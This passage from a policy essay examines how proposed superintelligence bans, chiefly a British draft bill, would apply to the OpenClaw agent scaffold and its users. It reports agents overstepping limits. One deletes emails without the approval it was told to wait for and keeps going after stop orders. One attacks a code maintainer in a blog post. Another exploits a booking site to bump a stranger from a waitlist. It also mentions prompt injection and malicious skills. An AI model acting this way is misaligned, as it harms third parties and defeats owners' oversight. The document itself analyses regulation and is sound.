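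OpenClaw is no longer purely a hobbyists' project. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and a non-profit foundation took over the software. By mid-2026 the foundation had full-time staff, donations from OpenAI and the University of Michigan, and engineering help from Nvidia, Microsoft and Tencent. Volunteers still do much of the work. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, had 933 contributors, 569 of them new, according to OpenClaw's announcement. The project was still issuing updates in October, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*.

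### What the software does

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, runs on the owner's computer and connects models, tools and messaging apps. The tools on Willison's installation could edit files, run commands, search the web and control a browser. The agent can also carry out scheduled tasks without a new instruction each time. Users add "skills", written instructions for particular kinds of work, and share them through a site called ClawHub. The OpenClaw documentation warns that in the main session the tools run directly on the owner's computer unless the owner sets up a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can affect.

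OpenClaw works with company-hosted models, such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and with models on the owner's hardware. Someone who connected it to three open-weight models on an eight-chip server would have something very close to the example agent. Most owners seem to choose a simpler arrangement. Xataka notes that a Mac mini, or even an old Android phone, can host the agent because the model runs elsewhere. ZeroClaw, a rival scaffold, is advertised as running on $10 hardware with less than five megabytes of memory, which is plausible for software that only passes messages between a model and its tools.

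Scaffolds of this kind are also easy to replace. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimated that the core of another rival, NanoClaw, is only about 4,000 lines of code. A ban on OpenClaw by name would therefore have the weaknesses of a list control.

Installation has also become much easier. Steinberger said in a March interview (Dawn, *OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming*) that he had deliberately not simplified it, so that people would stop and learn about the risks first. But version 2.0 simplified it by looking for AI subscriptions and local models the user already had. Nvidia offers a single command that installs OpenClaw together with open-weight models. Under a readiness clause, these changes could turn a lawful model into one that someone can "easily" make into a banned agent, without anyone altering the model.

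### Harms and mistakes

In February a user named Summer Yue asked her agent to suggest which emails to delete and told it to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to summarize the conversation to save space, and the summary left out her instruction to wait for approval. The agent began deleting emails and continued after she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer to stop it.

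Yue's case shows a weakness in definitions that depend on human approval. Her approval requirement existed only as a sentence in the agent's working memory, and once that sentence disappeared, the agent became unsupervised without anyone deciding that it should. Clause 5(4) of the British draft avoids this problem because it is based on what a system could do unsupervised.

Another incident that month shows how hard it can be for outsiders to prove that an agent acted on its own. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used charting library, rejected code from an account that appeared to belong to an OpenClaw agent. The account then published a blog post attacking him as prejudiced. Willison thought an agent might well do this on its own, but pointed out that its owner could also have told it to. Investigators would need the owner's records to determine which happened.

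The third case is closer to what legislators fear. According to TechSpot, an Australian man asked his agent, which was using Claude Opus 4.6, to make a gym booking. The agent discovered that the booking website did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It removed the person at the top of the waiting list and reported that its owner had moved from fourth place to third. The harm was trivial, but the agent did something like breaking into a computer system, one of the British draft's precursor skills, without being asked.

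OpenClaw also exposes its users to attack. Xataka reports a flaw that let an attacker take over an installation with a single click. It also reports that an audit by Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. The security firm VirusTotal later began scanning skills for the project. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The person directing a harmful act may therefore be a stranger to both the owner and the scaffold's author.

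### How companies and governments responded

Most large technology companies responded by building similar products. Nvidia, Microsoft, Xiaomi and LG based theirs on OpenClaw, while Google, Meta and OpenAI released their own agents. Nvidia also made software that isolates an agent from the rest of the computer. In TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang hails OpenClaw as helping the future of robotics*, Huang recommends monitoring each agent continuously and giving it only the access its task requires. This is good advice, but an owner who controls the computer can ignore it.

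China's government was divided over OpenClaw. Its cybersecurity authorities and IT ministry issued warnings, and in March the government moved to restrict the software's use at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. That month, people in Shenzhen queued to have it installed, and several local governments announced support for businesses built around it. The restrictions applied where they were easiest to enforce, since employers control office computers and can discipline staff. They are therefore weak evidence about whether a state could stop people from running agents at home.

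### Who would break the ban?

OpenClaw is good evidence that many people who barely know one another can assemble an agent, but it does not show that hobbyists can build the system the bills would ban. The foundation's examples of useful work include watching an inbox for messages from a child's school and finding out which iPad somebody bought. The most capable OpenClaw agents also depend on models that large companies trained, so their abilities are weak evidence of what people could do with models under a strict cap.

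Aguirre's tiers might apply to OpenClaw agents sooner than a ban on superintelligence would. An OpenClaw agent with a leading model is arguably strong in both autonomy and generality, which would put it in RT-2, the tier that requires an approved safety case before deployment. If every installation counted as a separate deployment, no authority could process the applications. Regulators would have to approve standard combinations of model, scaffold and permissions instead, and most owners would soon change their agent so that it no longer matched an approved combination.

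Suppose a better model is released and OpenClaw agents that use it reach the prohibited level. The table shows what each participant controls.

| Participant | Controls | Often does not know | Position under a ban on developing or deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the scaffold | The code and default settings | Which model and tools an owner will choose | Arguably a developer, but of a general tool |
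| Author of a skill | Instructions for one kind of work | Who will install them | Exposed if the skill serves a prohibited ability |
| Company that hosts the model | The model and the customer's account | What the agent can access on the owner's computer | Exposed once it knows what the customer is running |
| Publisher of an open-weight model | The model, until release | Who downloads it and why | Probably safe without a readiness clause or supply rule |
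| Company that rents out the server | The machine and the bill | What the machine is doing | Probably safe unless it knows |
| Owner | The choice of model, tools and permissions | How capable the combination is | Deploys the finished agent |

The owner is the clearest offender because only the owner brings the parts together and switches the agent on. TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, written by an employee of a security firm, similarly argues that accountability for ordinary losses stays with whoever granted the agent access. But many owners are also the people who understand the technology least. The foundation boasts that many of them had never written a line of code before. Prosecutions of such people would often fail if the offence required knowledge, as American drug law does, but without that requirement some of them would go to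 prison for installing a popular program.

The case against the scaffold's author is weaker. Steinberger compares OpenClaw to a hammer, which can injure its user but is still worth making. The comparison is fair for software that sorts email, but less convincing if the author learns that a new model has made the agent dangerous and keeps releasing updates that support that model. A reasonable rule would make the author liable from that point, not for the original publication. The rule would give the foundation a duty it could perform, such as removing support for a particular model, though any user could restore that support from an older copy.

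The company that hosts the model is in the best position to prevent harm. It knows what the model can do, has the customer's payment details and processes every request. An agent has to send the model a good deal of information about its task to get useful answers, so the company can see much of what the agent is doing, though not everything that happens on the owner's computer. A ban could require such companies to investigate signs of prohibited use and close the customer's account. This would be much easier for them than foreseeing every scaffold before they release a model.

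### Facilitation under the British draft

ControlAI's draft could apply to several of these people at once. A person who writes an OpenClaw skill for breaking into websites is facilitating the development of superintelligence, as the draft defines it. Clause 7(3) rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial or was part of research for another purpose, so a well-meaning security tester could be guilty too.

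This offence is harder to apply to a general scaffold, because its author wants the agent to be better at errands. A prosecutor would more likely allege recklessness. Under clause 8, the court must consider how foreseeable the risk was and whether the person failed to act on warnings. After the gym incident, the foundation could hardly claim that an OpenClaw agent would never exploit a weak website. It could still argue that a reasonable developer would have fixed what they could and carried on. A court would probably agree as long as the agents remained far from threatening the state.

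Contributors could also be prosecuted, since clause 22 covers anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offence. Prosecuting all 933 people who worked on version 2.0 would be unreasonable, as many of them fixed a single fault. Under the draft, judges are to consider each offender's role and degree of control only at sentencing. Exempting minor contributors would be better than relying on prosecutors not to charge them.

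Most of these people also live outside Britain. Clause 38 treats someone abroad as acting in Britain if they direct, control or materially influence activities there, and a court may consider who set the technical objectives. The foundation might meet this test if it assigned work to a British programmer. Publishing code for anyone to download would probably not be enough. The owner would be much easier to prosecute, because Clause 9 makes it an offence to intentionally operate a superintelligent system, and someone operating the agent at home in Britain is plainly acting there.

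### Inspecting an agent at home

The draft does not let inspectors enter a private dwelling, so nearly all of OpenClaw's hobbyist users would avoid inspection visits. They would still have to let an inspector test the agent on request, and refusing without a reasonable excuse carries up to two years in prison. But an owner could remove the most powerful tools before connecting the agent to the inspector's computer, and the inspector could not search the house for another copy.

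The bar on entering homes would not stop a criminal investigation, because magistrates in England and Wales can already authorize the police to search a home for evidence of a serious offence, and the draft's main offences would count. But the police would need grounds to believe that an offence had taken place, and they would have few if the agent was running unnoticed on a home computer. Officials would often learn about an agent only after it had caused trouble, just as home-made guns mostly enter the trace figures after police recover them. The court would then have to order the destruction of the software and every backup it could identify, but anyone who had already received a copy would keep it.

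Voluntary reports may be more useful than searches. The draft requires the government to set up a scheme that protects people who report an accidental breach, provided they had taken prescribed precautions. It also offers reduced liability to offenders who provide information about others. An owner who discovered that an update had made an agent alarmingly capable would have good reason to report it. The precautions would have to be simple enough for hobbyists to follow without a lawyer.

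### Accounts, servers and clusters

Accounts at model providers are the easiest thing to control. Xataka reports that Anthropic stopped OpenClaw users from running their agents on ordinary Claude subscriptions. The restriction did not block Claude completely, because the gym agent was using a Claude model in August and the setup program for version 2.0 still looked for Claude subscriptions. Customers can often pay for each request instead, or switch to another company. The foundation wants OpenClaw to support every model without favoring any, so changing supplier mostly means changing a setting.

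An owner refused by all the leading companies could switch to open-weight models. The best of these lag the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, so an owner who could afford to run one would be set back by about that long. The index combines many tests, so the lag for a particular skill, such as hacking, could be shorter or longer. In March, Steinberger still saw "quite a bit of a leap" between the best Chinese and American models.

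The lag also limits how long account controls could hold back a capability. If closed models reached the prohibited level first and only approved customers could use them, open-weight models might reach it about four months later. Regulators would have to stop the next open-weight release within that time, and its developer may be in another country.

Rented servers offer another point of control. Clause 12 of the British draft requires any supplier of AI computing power, however small, to report a suspicion that a customer is using it for an offence. The duty covers only chips and systems designed mainly for AI, so a company that rents out an ordinary server for OpenClaw's Gateway would not have to report a suspicion, even though the agent's memory and passwords might be on its machine. The draft also leaves unclear whether a company that sells access to a hosted model is supplying computing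 power or only answers. The reporting duty should explicitly cover hosted models.

Large clusters are the most visible target for regulation. An OpenClaw agent that calls a hosted model does most of its computing in the model provider's data centre, even if the agent software runs on its owner's Mac mini. Rules for a few large operators would therefore apply indirectly to a very large number of small users.

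### How much protection do home computers provide?

Supporters of rules for large operators can point out that home hardware limits the damage one person can do. A household might run a few capable agents at once, whereas over a thousand took part in the July incident at Hugging Face. Training a leading model at home is infeasible, and running one is expensive. Xataka reports that rising prices have made running one at home harder. On this view, officials should accept that some people will run modest agents privately and focus on companies that can run thousands.

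The main objection is that this protection shrinks as models become more efficient. Aguirre borrows an efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year from research on training image-recognition models. Nobody has shown that the same rate applies to running agents. If the computation needed to run an agent of a given ability did fall that fast, a task that needs eight H100 chips today would need about three in a year and one in a little over two years. Higher hardware prices could delay this, but they would have to keep rising very fast to cancel it out.

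Each argument is right about a different period. Regulating large operators would probably reach most of the capable agents that people run today, and would intrude on privacy far less than searching homes. It would reach fewer of them as open-weight models improved and became cheaper to run. Regulators could measure that change by installing OpenClaw on an ordinary home computer every few months, connecting it to the best open-weight model the computer can run, and testing what the agent can do.
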